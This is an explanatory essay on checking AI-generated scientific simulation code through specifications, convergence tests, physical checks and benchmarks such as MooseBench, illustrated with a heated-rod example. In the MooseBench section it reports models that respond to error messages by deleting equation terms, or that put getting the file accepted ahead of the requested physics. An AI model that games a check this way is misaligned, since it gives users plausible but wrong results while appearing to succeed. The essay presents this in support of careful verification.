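# Checking AI-written scientific simulations that their users could not derive themselves

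## What has to be checked, and why a clean run is not enough

A simulation code is a program that computes an approximate solution of equations describing a physical system, such as the air around a wing or the heat in a battery. Until recently, the people who wrote these programs had usually learned at least some of the mathematics inside them. Now an AI model can write the program from a description in ordinary language, so people can get a simulation without having learned that mathematics. An agent (an AI model that can run code, read the results and revise its work over many steps) can also run the program, fix what breaks and return finished plots. *Large language models for partial differential equation workflows* (Wan, Zhang and Sun, 2026) reviews many systems of this kind, including some that write solvers from scratch and others that configure established packages.

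The person who receives the plots may be unable to derive any of the method. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes such a case. Mishra-Sharma, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wanted a new version of a Boltzmann solver, a program cosmologists use to predict the statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. Mishra-Sharma knew the subject in outline but lacked the expertise to write a solver in any reasonable time. An agent running the model Claude Opus 4.6 built one over a few days, while Mishra-Sharma checked on it occasionally by phone. The solver's various outputs agreed to within one percent with those of CLASS, an established solver, though it was not acceptably accurate in every regime. For part of the build, the agent tested the code at only one choice of the physical parameters, and no plot would have revealed this.

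According to *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research* (2026), the slow step in AI-assisted research appears to be moving from writing code to verifying it. For simulations, "verifying" has a more exact meaning than in everyday speech.

### Equations, grids and errors

A differential equation relates a quantity to its own rates of change. For heat in a solid, the equation relates how fast the temperature at a point changes to how sharply the temperature profile bends there. A complete problem also needs boundary conditions, which specify what happens at the edges, and, if the system changes over time, initial conditions, which specify its starting state. Practical problems generally have no solution that can be written as a formula, so programs solve a discretised version, which replaces the continuous equations with arithmetic on a finite grid and finite time steps.

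Because of the replacement, even a program without a single mistake gives an answer that differs from the exact solution. This difference, called the discretisation error, shrinks toward zero only as the grid gets finer. A nonzero error therefore does not by itself prove that the code contains a mistake. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, 2026) points out that a check has to separate the discrepancies that any numerical method produces from those that a coding mistake produces. The check's tolerance also has to suit the quantity being checked.

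Engineers also distinguish verification from validation, though the words are synonyms in ordinary English. Verification means checking that the program solves the chosen equations correctly, while validation means checking that those equations describe the real system well enough for the purpose. Roache (1998), in *Verification of Codes and Calculations*, repeats the short definitions common in fluid dynamics, "solving the equations right" for verification and "solving the right equations" for validation. Roache gives the example of applying a code for incompressible flow to a spacecraft re-entering the atmosphere at Mach 20. The answer will be useless even if the code solves its equations perfectly.

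Verification has two parts. Code verification looks for mistakes in the program, using problems with a known exact answer. Solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result when the exact answer is unknown. According to Roy's (2004) *Review of Code and Solution Verification Procedures for Computational Simulation*, developers generally need to verify the code only once for a given set of coding options, but solution verification is needed for every simulation that differs significantly from earlier ones. Even a proven code gives a poor answer on too coarse a grid, yet Roache complains that buyers of commercial packages expect a really good code to make solution verification unnecessary.

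Code verification relies above all on the order of accuracy. For each discretisation method, theory gives the power of the grid spacing with which the error should shrink, and this power is the formal order. In a second-order method the error goes with the square of the spacing, so halving the spacing should cut the error to a quarter. The observed order is the power that someone measures by running the code on successively finer grids. Where the exact solution is available, two runs are enough. If E₁ is the error on the fine grid, E₂ the error on the coarse grid and r the ratio of the coarse spacing to the fine one, the observed order is

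p = ln(E₂/E₁) / ln r

If halving the grid spacing reduces the error from 0.008 to 0.002, the observed order is p = 2. Roy recommends a match between observed and formal order as the acceptance test for a code, because it is the hardest test to satisfy and so the most sensitive to coding mistakes. A mismatch does not always mean there is a bug, because kinks in the solution or using only grids that are too coarse can also distort the observed order. Roy ranks expert judgement, in which a specialist judges whether the output looks right, as the least rigorous test.

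Most of these tests need a test oracle, which is a source of correct answers to check a program's output against. Mishra-Sharma had CLASS as an oracle, but many users have none, because people write simulations to find out what they don't yet know. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018), a review of 62 studies, lists the missing oracle among the main obstacles to testing such programs.

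### Runs that finish and are wrong

A clean run shows only that the computer could carry out the instructions, not that they were right. Lei (2026), in *FUSION*, gives an example from nuclear physics. A user wants a general-purpose AI assistant to write an input file for FRESCO, an established program for nuclear reactions, using a particular published model of the force between a neutron and a nucleus. That model scales every radius with the cube root of the target's mass number, but FRESCO by default adds the cube root of the projectile's mass number. For a neutron striking zirconium-90, the two factors are 4.48 and 5.48, so every radius comes out 22% too large unless the input file switches the extra term off. Even with this error, the program ends normally and prints a smooth curve, with no warning. FRESCO and the published model are both sound, but the input file has not accounted for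 their different radius conventions.

This is a silent failure, a run that finishes without warning and looks plausible but is wrong. Even the exit status, the number a program returns to the operating system to indicate success or failure, can be wrong. TALYS, another nuclear code that Lei covers, returns the status for success after a fatal error.

Silent failures are much older than AI. Kanewala and Bieman mention scientists who thought they needed a different physical model or new algorithms, but later traced the problem to small faults in the code. Agents probably change which mistakes reach the user, however. Several of the systems that Wan and colleagues describe use crashes, invalid numbers and error logs to repair their programs, so the mistakes that remain when the user sees the code will tend to be those that leave no such traces. A clean run was at least modest evidence of care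 when a person wrote the program, but it is weaker evidence when an agent keeps revising until the run is clean. Hamdi and colleagues warn that a program can run successfully and give plausible output while carrying out the wrong computation.

Many researchers nonetheless judge generated code by running it. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analyses 527 written accounts from a summer 2025 survey, each describing one occasion when a researcher used an AI tool for programming. Researchers mentioned running the generated code in 52.8% of the accounts, automated tests in 3% and review by another person in 2%. Their confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably related to the checks they reported, but it rose with their trust in the tool and with how capable they felt of managing without it. The accounts are recollections and predate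 the current agents, so the percentages may have changed. The finding about confidence is more worrying, because it suggests that feeling sure of a result is a poor guide to whether anyone has tested it.

### Opaque code, and code with a single user

Scientists have relied for decades on programs they do not understand. In *A Tool-Invariant Framework for Teaching and Assessing Computational Methods*, the physicist Larry Engelhardt (2026) argues that nobody reads the source of a linear-algebra library before calling it, and that nobody should. The library routine is opaque to the person who calls it, but it implements published algorithms, has been tested for decades, and has millions of users whose combined experience would have exposed a systematic error. A generated simulation is equally opaque and has one user, who has to do all the checking alone and start again with every new program.

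Someone who asks an agent for a to-do list application can find out whether it works by using it, but someone who asks for a physics simulation learns very little that way, because a wrong trajectory produces as good-looking a plot as a right one.

Durán and Formanek (2018) argue in *Grounds for trust* that opacity alone does not make a simulation untrustworthy. No human can survey every step of a large computation, they argue, so requiring complete insight would rule out belief in most simulations, including those that experts write. In their view, belief is justified by the reliability of the process that produced the result. They name four sources of evidence for that reliability: verification and validation, robustness analysis, a history of successful and unsuccessful implementations, and expert knowledge. A program that an agent wrote this morning has no history, and its user lacks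 the expert knowledge. The user therefore has to rely more heavily on verification, validation and robustness analysis, which are still available.

Even if the process is taken to be the AI model, which has a record because it has written many programs, that record gives only the odds that a new program is right. If a model gets nine solvers out of ten right, a user still can't tell whether theirs is the wrong one, or how large its error would be. Engelhardt adds that the limits of a model's competence are jagged and invisible, so success on one problem is weak evidence of success on a similar one.

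The contrast also slightly overstates how far libraries can be trusted. Roache accepts that extensive use builds confidence in a code but does not count it as verification. Kanewala and Bieman cite a comparison in which several software systems written for geoscientists produced reasonable yet essentially different results. A large number of users can all overlook the same error, but together they still find many that a single user would miss, so that part of Engelhardt's argument holds.

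Roache argues that reading source code, whether our own or someone else's, does not verify it, even if we read it "interminably". If reading counted, the programmer's own reading would be a partial verification, and "We know it does not prove a thing." Roache grants that reading can be useful and can add to confidence, but verification in his technical sense treats the code as a black box. The tester runs it on finer and finer grids and checks whether the error shrinks as it should. A code that passes could still be wrong, but only through some strange piece of programming, such as a limit on a parameter that the tests never reached.

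Recent AI-assisted work gives some support for this. Lei writes packages of instructions and scripts, called skills, that help agents operate nuclear-physics codes. Repeated review of one such package found 30 defects. Inspection found none of them, even though Lei had inspected the scripts right after writing them. The defects were found when the test scripts ran on a second machine, when someone switched off the safeguards one at a time, and when the reviewer, an AI model, could run the real program. This is only one package, and the defects were in the material around a physics code, not in a solver. Still, Roache's position is encouraging for users who cannot read the code, because verification does not depend on reading it. It also means that an agent's assurance that it has reread its own program is very weak evidence that the program is correct.

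### Testing a solver without being able to derive it

All of this rests on the fact that testing a solver can require much less knowledge than deriving it. Jason Wei's essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of sudoku, which is slow to solve but trivial to check. John D. Cook's *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) applies the idea to differential equations. Students learn techniques for solving these equations that they cannot yet justify, but they can check a solution by substituting it into the equation.

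Checking a program is not always easier than writing it. Wei points out that following someone else's data-processing program and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it. In extreme cases checking is harder. No procedure can decide for every program whether it will stop, though anyone can write a program that stops. Wei also observes that preparation can make checking easier, as when test cases with ample coverage make it quick to check a program that would be tedious to read. In a simulation, however, much of the expertise goes into preparing the test cases.

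Mathematical proofs can be checked more decisively than simulations. *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?* (2026) contrasts AI in physics with AI in mathematics, where proof assistants such as Lean independently check whether each step of a formal proof is valid. A solver returns approximate numbers. Putting them back into the intended equations leaves a remainder, the residual, which is small at best, and someone has to decide how small is small enough. Engelhardt acknowledges that simple checks limit the room for undetected errors without eliminating it. A stronger method uses manufactured solutions, functions that the tester chooses in advance and makes exact by adding a suitable source term to the equations. In Engelhardt's view, this method demands real expertise in the code, which the user lacks. The agent also usually runs the checks itself, so doubts about the agent apply to the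 checks too. That is one reason Engelhardt includes deciding what counts as evidence among the tasks that people must keep.

AI researchers study the wider problem as scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people judge AI work they could not do or fully assess unaided. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) describes two standard definitions of the term. The older one concerns making good use of scarce human attention when training AI models. The later one, from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022), concerns supervising systems that may surpass their supervisors in most of the relevant skills. Bowman and colleagues propose experiments with non-experts who understand the task and act in good faith, but lack some skill or knowledge they need both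 to do the task reliably and to oversee a model doing it. A person with an unfamiliar solver is in the same position, but without the specialists who evaluate the outcome at the end of the experiments.

Bodkin and colleagues know of no documented case in which a leading AI developer uses scalable-oversight protocols in production. Computational scientists have had working procedures for testing solvers for decades, but they devised them for people who knew the mathematics. The use of these programs depends on how far the asymmetry holds for someone who does not, and that may well differ from one check to the next.

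### The rod example

A very small problem is enough to compare the checks. Take a thin rod of length 1, with a heat source along its length and both ends at temperature zero. Once the temperature has stopped changing, it obeys the equation for steady heat conduction:

−k u″ = f for x between 0 and 1, with u(0) = u(1) = 0

Here u(x) is the temperature at position x, u″ is its second derivative (how sharply the profile bends), k is the material's conductivity and f is the heat supplied per unit length. The example sets k = 1 and f = π² sin(πx), so the exact solution is u = sin(πx), which is zero at both ends and 1 in the middle. Differentiating sin(πx) twice confirms this, because it gives −π² sin(πx), and the minus sign in the equation turns that into f.

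The code divides the rod into equal intervals of width h and looks for the temperatures uᵢ at the grid points xᵢ. It replaces the second derivative by a central difference, which uses each point and its two neighbours:

−k (uᵢ₋₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₊₁) / h² = f(xᵢ)

There is one such equation for each interior point, and the program solves them together. Expanding the neighbouring temperatures in a Taylor series around xᵢ shows that the difference formula equals u″ + (h²/12) u⁽⁴⁾ plus smaller terms, where u⁽⁴⁾ is the fourth derivative. The leading error is proportional to h², so the formal order is two. Roy obtains the same order in space for the time-dependent heat equation.

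The faulty version of the code differs only in using k = 1.01 where the user asked for k = 1, a 1% error in the conductivity. It correctly solves the equation for a rod of slightly different material, so it is wrong only because the user specified a different rod.

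## Stating the intended problem and comparing it with the code

If the user had asked only for "the temperature in a heated rod", nobody could call a conductivity of 1.01 a mistake. The user therefore needs a written specification before any code exists, exact enough that a wrong program visibly differs from it.

### What the user writes down

A specification for a simulation gives the domain (the region of space and, if the system changes, the period of time). It states the equations and where they come from, the boundary and initial conditions, and every parameter value with its unit. It also includes the quantity the user wants, the largest acceptable error in that quantity, and a prediction of its sign and rough size.

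The statement of the intended problem leaves out the numerical method. In *Debunking the Myth that Upfront Requirements are Infeasible for Scientific Computing Software*, Smith, Srinivasan and Shankar (2019) advise scientists to record the physics first and choose the method later, because the first choice of method is likely to change and the physics is much less likely to. This order also suits users who could not choose between methods themselves.

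Their own template is longer, with tables of units and symbols, a list of assumptions and a section for "properties of a correct solution". They illustrate it with a program for studying how molten alloys solidify. In the experiment behind the program, a water jet cools the bottom of a cylindrical mould while thermocouples (electrical temperature sensors) record the temperature at several heights. The temperature should therefore never fall with height, a property the team could write down without solving an equation. They knew it at the outset and built it into the tests, which later exposed a mistake in the calibration of the thermocouples.

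Many computational scientists consider such documents infeasible because they discover the requirements only as they program. Smith and colleagues accept that nobody starts with complete requirements. They recommend writing the document early and revising it throughout the project, so that it always reads as if the project had begun with it. This works for equations and assumptions but not for the prediction, because a prediction revised after the run will match the results even if the code is wrong. The user should date the prediction and not change it afterwards.

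The physicist John Wheeler advised, "Never make a calculation before you know the answer", which Mahajan (2016), in *Art of Insights*, took as the theme of a talk. *Start-up & Pre-Analysis*, a lesson from the engineering-software company Ansys, applies a similar idea to a swept wing at 84% of the speed of sound. Before the simulation, the lesson estimates the lift coefficient, a dimensionless measure of lift. It starts from the known behaviour of an infinitely long wing, corrects for the wing's finite length and sweep and then for the compressibility of the air, and gets 0.2141 for the half-wing in the simulation. It also predicts that the simulated value will be somewhat lower, because the hand calculation leaves out the shock wave on the wing. A simulated value of 0.25 would therefore need an explanation, even though it would not look odd on its own.

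### Taking the equations from a book

A user who cannot derive the equations could ask the model for them, and the model would often be right. Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics* that language models may explain the physics correctly and still fail to put every term into the code. But if the model has misunderstood the problem, its equations and code can contain the same mistake, and comparing them will not reveal it. Equations in a textbook or published paper do not depend on how the model interpreted the request. For heat flow, the user could consult Lienhard and Lienhard's *A Heat Transfer Textbook* (2024), which is online at MIT.

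Books usually give a general equation, which the user has to cut down to the case in hand. Notes on heat conduction from BYU (Brigham Young University) give this one:

∇·(k∇T) + g = ρ c ∂T/∂t

Here T is the temperature, k the conductivity, g the heat generated per unit volume, ρ the density and c the heat capacity. The notes derive the equation from an energy balance over an arbitrary volume, but the user can skip the derivation and go through the terms. The rod's temperature has stopped changing, so the right-hand side is zero. The temperature varies only along x and the conductivity is constant, so the first term becomes k u″. This leaves k u″ + f = 0, which is the rod equation rearranged.

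The user needs to know what each symbol means and why some terms drop out, but this takes far less knowledge than deriving the equation. The user can still make mistakes. In a rod made of two metals, for example, the conductivity k varies along x and cannot be moved outside the derivative, so the specification should state the assumption of constant conductivity next to the equation. It should also state the source's conventions, because mismatched conventions caused the FRESCO error.

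Filled in for the rod, the specification looks like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Domain | 0 ≤ x ≤ 1, one dimension, no change over time |
| Equation | −k u″ = f, with constant k |
| Source of the equation | General heat equation in the BYU notes, reduced as above |
| Boundary conditions | u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 0 |
| Initial conditions | None, because the problem is steady |
| Parameters | k = 1, f = π² sin(πx), length 1, all dimensionless |
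| Quantity wanted | Temperature in the middle, u(0.5) |
| Largest acceptable error | 0.005 |
| Prediction | Positive, symmetric, highest in the middle, between 0.79 and 1.23 there |

The predicted range comes from a standard formula. With a uniform heat source f, a rod of length 1 with both ends at zero reaches f/(8k) in the middle. The actual source never exceeds π², which gives an upper limit of 1.23. Its average along the rod is 2π, which gives 0.79. The true peak should be higher than 0.79 because the source is strongest in the middle, farthest from the cold ends.

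On a fine grid, the faulty code gives about 0.990 in the middle. This is well inside the predicted range, but the error of 0.01 is twice what the user can accept. The parameter line is more useful for catching this error. If the program sets k = 1.01 on its own line, even someone who cannot differentiate a sine can see that the number differs from the specification. The comparison is harder when the program computes k from other numbers, and much harder when the user has to check whether a whole term is missing.

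### Rebuilding the equations from an input file

Song and colleagues automate the comparison for MOOSE, an open-source framework for simulations that combine several kinds of physics. A MOOSE user normally writes an input file that selects ready-made components, and MOOSE supplies the solver. Components called Kernels each add a term to the equations, and other components set the boundary conditions.

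MOOSE uses the weak form of an equation, which results from multiplying the equation by an arbitrary test function ψ and integrating over the domain. For the rod, with ψ zero at both ends, integration by parts gives

∫ k u′ψ′ dx − ∫ f ψ dx = 0

The HeatConduction Kernel contributes the first integral, and the HeatSource Kernel contributes the second. Because every component has a fixed mathematical meaning, a program can use a lookup table to reconstruct the equation from the file without running the simulation.

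A language model first reads the user's description and extracts what Song and colleagues call a physics contract, a structured list of the terms, boundary and initial conditions, coefficients and time scheme (whether the problem is steady or changes over time). The model then writes the input file, using the contract as a checklist. Next, an ordinary program with no AI looks up the file's components in a table and assembles a second contract from them. The table covers 762 of the 766 Kernel terms in the benchmark's reference files. The program logs any Kernel missing from the table and leaves it out of the score. It matches variables by the operators that act on them, so different variable names don't affect the comparison.

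The program then compares the two contracts item by item and computes the Intent Fidelity Score:

IFS = 1 − (Σ wⱼ failⱼ) / (Σ wⱼ)

Each item j in the reference contract has a weight wⱼ, and failⱼ is 1 if the file does not match the item and 0 if it does. The weight is 4 for a missing time derivative, 3 for a wrong main operator, 2 for a wrong type of boundary condition, 1 for a wrong value and 0.7 for a missing source term. Song and colleagues describe these weights as engineering choices, not physical constants.

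A simplified scoring of the rod might assign 3 points to the conduction term, 0.7 to the source term, 2 to each of the two boundary conditions and 1 to the value of k, for a total of 8.7. If the file replaces one fixed end temperature with a condition on the heat flux, it scores 1 − 2/8.7 = 0.77. If it leaves out the heat source, it scores 1 − 0.7/8.7 = 0.92, even though the computed temperature is then zero along the whole rod.

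The method sends a file back for repair only if it scores below 0.85. The model then receives the list of mismatches, with instructions to fix only those. It gets at most two rounds, and a revision replaces the earlier file only if it scores higher. Under the simplified scoring, the method would never send back the rod simulation without its heat source. A user of such a tool would do better to read the list of mismatches than to rely on the score.

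The loop succeeded in one of the worked cases. In this case, a substance v diffuses and decays along a line, producing a second substance u. The model's first file ran without error but had no term linking u to v, and it fixed the value of u at the right-hand end, where the description specified zero flux. The file scored 0.62. The report listed both mistakes, and after one repair the score was 0.98.

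### MooseBench

To measure how often such failures happen, Song and colleagues built MooseBench, a set of 220 simulation tasks in seven families of physics. Nearly half concern heat conduction, and the others include elasticity, plasticity and flow through porous rock. Each task describes the physics in words, without MOOSE's vocabulary, and comes with an input file written by an expert. The reference contract for scoring comes from that file, and the models are not given it.

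The main test compared two ways of repairing the generated files. In one, the model received only MOOSE's error messages, and in the other it received the mismatches in the equations. Percentages are of all 220 tasks.

| Model | Feedback | Ran | Ran and scored at least 0.85 | Ran but scored below 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Error messages | 83.2% | 43.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Equations | 91.4% | 60.0% | 31.4% |
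| GPT-5.4 | Error messages | 82.3% | 42.3% | 40.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Equations | 86.8% | 56.8% | 30.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Error messages | 74.1% | 35.0% | 39.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | Equations | 87.7% | 60.0% | 27.7% |

When repairs relied on error messages alone, 39–40% of the tasks ended with a file that ran but solved the wrong physics. These were about half of the files that ran. Feedback on the equations reduced the share to 28–31% of all tasks, still about a third of the files that ran.

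A file counts as having run if MOOSE finishes normally, starts solving before the first error, or goes two seconds without an error, so some of these runs may have failed later. The two arms also differ in their starting point as well as their feedback, because the equation-guided files started from a physics contract and the others from the bare description. In a separate comparison, writing from a contract without feedback raised Sonnet's average score from 0.744 to 0.800, and feedback added another 0.016. DeepSeek gained more from the feedback than from the contract. For a strong model, much of the benefit may come from having the problem stated explicitly first.

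Error messages can even lead a model to make a file worse. When a component refers to an undefined material property, the model often deletes the component, which removes both the error and a term of the equation. In one elasticity task, the model deleted all the stress terms and the score fell from 0.61 to zero. In another trial, the researchers asked a model to prioritize getting MOOSE to accept the file. The task described a two-dimensional steel part that absorbs carbon as it heats, but MOOSE accepted a file that modeled a one-dimensional line with a temperature and no carbon.

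Another MOOSE agent has a much higher reported success rate. *Deploying Frontier Agentic Technology in MOOSEnger, a Multiphysics-Capable AI Assistant* (Abulawi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 179 of 200 tasks (about 90%) when it had documentation, automatic checks and a repair loop, and 10 of 200 without them. The checks cover brackets, component names, parameter names and whether MOOSE accepts the file. A solution also had to match the requested physics, but the paper gives no rule for scoring this, so the 90% is hard to compare with the MooseBench figures.

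The MooseBench percentages are for models that have since been overtaken. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both came out in April 2026, and stronger models have followed. *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages* (Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan, 2026) tested both on input files for a different program. Opus 4.7 wrote 20 of 30 correctly, by an automatic count that no expert had confirmed, compared with 9 of 30 for Opus 4 a year earlier. On the hardest of the three tasks, neither new model got any of its ten files right. Newer models would probably do better on MooseBench too, but some of the silent failures may well remain.

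### What the score leaves out

The Intent Fidelity Score covers only the equations in the file. It does not reflect whether the grid is fine enough, whether the solver has converged or how large the discretisation error is, so a simulation with a perfect score still needs full solution verification.

The comparison can miss wrong numerical values even within the equations. It accepts any coefficient within 10% of the reference, so the rod with k = 1.01 would score a perfect 1. It can also miss larger errors, particularly where the file computes a coefficient through a chain of material settings that the program does not follow. Song and colleagues made 30 pairs of correct and altered simulations, all of which ran and converged. Missing terms and wrong boundary conditions lowered the score, but some wrong coefficients left it near 1 even though they changed the computed field considerably.

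They therefore add a Material Consistency Score, the fraction of the reference's coefficients and material properties that the file reproduces. Of the 176 files that could be compared this way, 32 scored high on equations and low on materials. The second score has the same 10% tolerance, so the rod would pass it too. Equation-guided repair did not help with coefficients either. For Sonnet, the score's term component rose from 0.750 to 0.906, but its coefficient component fell from 0.737 to 0.485. Some of that fall may be an artefact, since the program read at least one coefficient as text and counted it as wrong.

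The method also needs software whose parts correspond to terms of an equation. In small trials, Song and colleagues had some success with four other systems (FEniCS, FreeFEM, FiPy and Devito) by analysing the code without running it. OpenFOAM, a package for fluid flow, does not expose the weak form directly and would need a different approach. A solver that an agent writes from scratch, like the rod code, has no standard components to look up. A user could ask the agent to build the simulation in a system such as MOOSE or FEniCS, partly because the equations are easier to recover from the code.

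In everyday use there is no expert's file to compare with, so the reference contract is the one the model extracted from the user's description. If the description asks for convective cooling at one end and the model takes this to mean a fixed temperature, the contract and the file will agree and the score will be high despite the mistake. In one of the paper's examples, this substitution caused an error of about 80 kelvin near the boundary. The experiments also show that files tend to be only as faithful as the contracts behind them.

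The user can close much of this gap with their own specification. A contract is a short list of terms, conditions and numbers, so the user can compare it with the specification line by line without reading any code. If the two agree, the automatic comparison then checks the file against the contract. Validation is still needed to test whether the equations suit the real system.

### Checking LAMMPS input files

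LAMMPS is a widely used program for molecular dynamics, which simulates a material by following the motion of its atoms. Its input language is easy to get wrong because command order matters and much depends on default values. Holbrook and colleagues designed a checking procedure for scientists who can say what they want to simulate but do not know this language well.

First, a program rewrites the generated script in a standard form, removing comments, writing out loops and replacing variables with their values where possible. A parser then checks each command against a grammar of the language. If the script passes, LAMMPS runs it for only ten time steps. If that run fails, the procedure replaces the model of the forces between atoms with an empty placeholder and tries again to see whether the force model caused the failure. Finally, an expert in the physics goes through a checklist for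 the task, with target values and tolerances for quantities such as crystal spacing, cell size, temperature, time step and heating rate. The checklist serves the same purpose as the parameter lines of a specification.

Eight models each wrote ten scripts for each of three tasks. In the hardest task, a niobium projectile hits a niobium target at 2 kilometres per second. Of the 80 scripts for this task, 48 passed the parser, 13 ran (two of them only with the placeholder) and one was correct. Many scripts gave the speed as 2000, the value in metres per second, but they measured speed in ångströms per picosecond, so the right number was 20 and the projectile would have flown a hundred times too fast. If the specification gives the speed with its unit, the user can catch this error with one conversion.

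Holbrook and colleagues also packaged the three automatic stages for agents to use while writing scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 each attempted every task once, and five of the six scripts were correct, including Opus's script for the niobium impact. Six runs are too few to estimate a success rate. The agents' first drafts already passed most of the checks, so the agents made few repairs in response, and the checks may have contributed little to the scripts' correctness.

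The sixth script, Sonnet's attempt at the impact, passed every automatic stage. It multiplied the dimensions of the simulation cell by the crystal spacing one time too many, which made the cell 3.3 times too long in each direction and about 36 times too large in volume. Holbrook and colleagues point out that a person could find this error by looking at a picture of the system or at its thermodynamic output. A user whose specification gives the cell's size in nanometres could also find it by comparing that figure with the dimensions LAMMPS prints when it creates the cell.

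## Testing against physical laws and known answers

Comparing a program with the specification shows which problem it is written to solve, but the user has to run it and test the output to learn whether it solves that problem. Many of these tests need no known answer, because physical laws limit what a right answer can look like. Engelhardt lists nine kinds of check for physics students. Most take minutes, and all use physics or mathematics rather than programming.

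### Units, bounds, symmetry and limits

A simple way to test a program's units is to run the same problem in two sets of units. Suppose a metal rod has a length L of 0.1 metres and a conductivity k of 200 watts per metre per kelvin, and is heated uniformly at a rate f of one million watts per cubic metre. With the length included, the formula behind the specification's prediction becomes fL²/(8k), so the middle should be 6.25 kelvin hotter than the ends. In millimetres, the length is 100, the conductivity 0.2 and the heating 0.001, and the program must return 6.25 kelvin again. If it doesn't, the code probably still contains a number in metres. This test doesn't apply to the specification's rod example, which is dimensionless.

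The rod's temperature has a lower bound. Heat enters all along the rod and both ends are at zero, so no interior point can be colder than zero. To check this, the user only needs to ask for the lowest interior temperature. A source term with the wrong sign would make every interior temperature negative, so the simulation would fail this check.

The rod can be tested for symmetry. Turning it end for end changes neither the heating nor the end temperatures, so the temperatures at x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 must agree to within rounding error. A program that skips the last grid point or treats one end differently will usually fail this test.

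A limiting case removes part of the problem. Engelhardt's example is a projectile with air resistance, which must follow a parabola when the drag is zero. For the rod, the natural limit is to remove the heat source, and the temperature must then be zero everywhere.

The faulty rod code passes all of these checks. On a grid of 10 intervals, it gives a temperature of 0.8076 at both x = 0.3 and x = 0.7, while the correct code gives 0.8157 at both. The checks compare the answer only with itself or with zero, so they can't detect an error that makes every temperature 1% too low.

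### Changing the input

In a metamorphic test, the tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output. For example, doubling the heat source in the rod must double every temperature. The faulty code passes this test, with the temperature at the middle of the rod rising from 0.9983 to 1.9966.

Changing the conductivity from 1 to 2 should halve the temperatures. Whether this test catches a program that uses 1.01 instead of 1 depends on the cause of the error. If the program multiplies the requested value by 1.01, the temperatures still halve and the test misses the error. If the program always uses 1.01, whatever value is requested, the temperatures don't change, and the user can detect the error without knowing any correct temperature.

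The user needs to know that the relation holds for the equation in the specification. In a material whose conductivity varies with temperature, doubling the heat does not generally double the temperature, so a correct program would fail the test.

A faulty program can also pass because the test inputs never reach the faulty part. *Kaizen* (Ludwig, Anklesaria and colleagues, 2026) tested AI translations of scientific programs from CUDA, which runs on Nvidia's graphics processors, to OpenMP, which runs on a wider range of hardware. One program simulates neurons, which cannot fire again for a short refractory period after firing. The translation lacked the line that counts this period down, but it still matched the original's output on three of the developers' test inputs, the longest of which covered 50 time steps. The missing line makes no difference until a neuron has fired, so a short run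 may never reveal it.

*Kaizen* looks for such faults by generating many more inputs and running both versions on each. It also makes metamorphic changes to the original source code, such as adding unused variables, and checks whether the model still translates it correctly. The study used small specialised models as translators, so their error rates are a poor guide to those of current agents, but a few fixed inputs are a weak test no matter who wrote the code.

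AI models can propose metamorphic tests too. *Multi-Agent Specification-based Metamorphic Testing of FMU-Based Simulations* (2026) describes agents that extract requirements for a simulation model, derive relations between its inputs and outputs, and turn those relations into tests. The relations can use only the variables that the packaged model exposes, and repeated runs may produce different tests. A user can check the relations without reading the test code, and each one should make sense as a plain statement about the physics.

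### Following the heat

Conservation laws can be more revealing, because they connect numbers from different parts of a calculation. In a steady rod, all the heat from the source must leave through the ends. Heat flow is the conductivity times the temperature gradient, so the flow out of the left end is approximately k(u₁ − u₀)/h, and a matching expression gives the flow out of the right end.

On 10 intervals, the heat source totals 6.2314 over the interior grid points. In the correct code, the temperature next to each end is 0.311571, so the flows through the two ends total 2 × 0.311571/0.1 = 6.2314, which balances the source. The faulty code uses a conductivity of 1.01 instead of the intended 1, and the temperature next to each end is 0.308486. If the program calculates the flows with its own conductivity, they still total 6.2314. If the user recalculates them with the intended conductivity,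 they total 6.1697, which is 1% less than the source.

The balance is so exact because adding the program's equations over all the interior points cancels every term except the flows at the ends. This happens even if the conductivity is wrong, as long as the solver and the check use the same value. A check should therefore take its inputs from the specification and is best done outside the program. For the rod, a spreadsheet with two temperatures, the grid spacing and k = 1 is enough.

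The source needs to be checked the same way, since a program with the wrong source would balance just as well. The specification implies a total of 2π, or about 6.2832, and the program's total of 6.2314 is 0.8% lower only because the grid is coarse. Engelhardt's rule is that the system under test must never be the sole authority on whether it passed. The rod example shows that this rule must also cover the numbers that go into a check.

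| Check on 10 intervals | Correct code | Faulty code | Exposes the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest interior temperature | 0.3116 | 0.3085 | No |
| Temperatures at x = 0.3 and x = 0.7 | 0.8157 and 0.8157 | 0.8076 and 0.8076 | No |
| No heat source | 0 everywhere | 0 everywhere | No |
| Midpoint before and after doubling the source | 1.0083 and 2.0165 | 0.9983 and 1.9966 | No |
| Heat leaving, with the code's own k (supplied: 6.2314) | 6.2314 | 6.2314 | No |
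| Heat leaving, with k = 1 (supplied: 6.2314) | 6.2314 | 6.1697 | Yes |

### Exact solutions

An exact solution gives the size of the answer as well as its shape. Engelhardt advises running any method on a case with an exact solution before running it on one without. But complex equations have few exact solutions, Roy explains, and those few often involve significant simplifications. A simplification can remove the term that the user wants to test.

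Roy's example is Couette flow, where fluid fills a narrow gap between a fixed plate and a moving one. The velocity rises in a straight line from zero at the fixed plate to full speed at the moving plate. In the equations' diffusion term, viscosity multiplies the second derivative of the velocity. The second derivative of a straight line is zero, so the term is zero whatever the viscosity. A program with a viscosity ten times too large would still give the right profile.

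Similarly, when the rod has no heat source and end temperatures of 0 and 1, the solution is u = x for every conductivity, and the faulty code reproduces it to the last digit on any grid.

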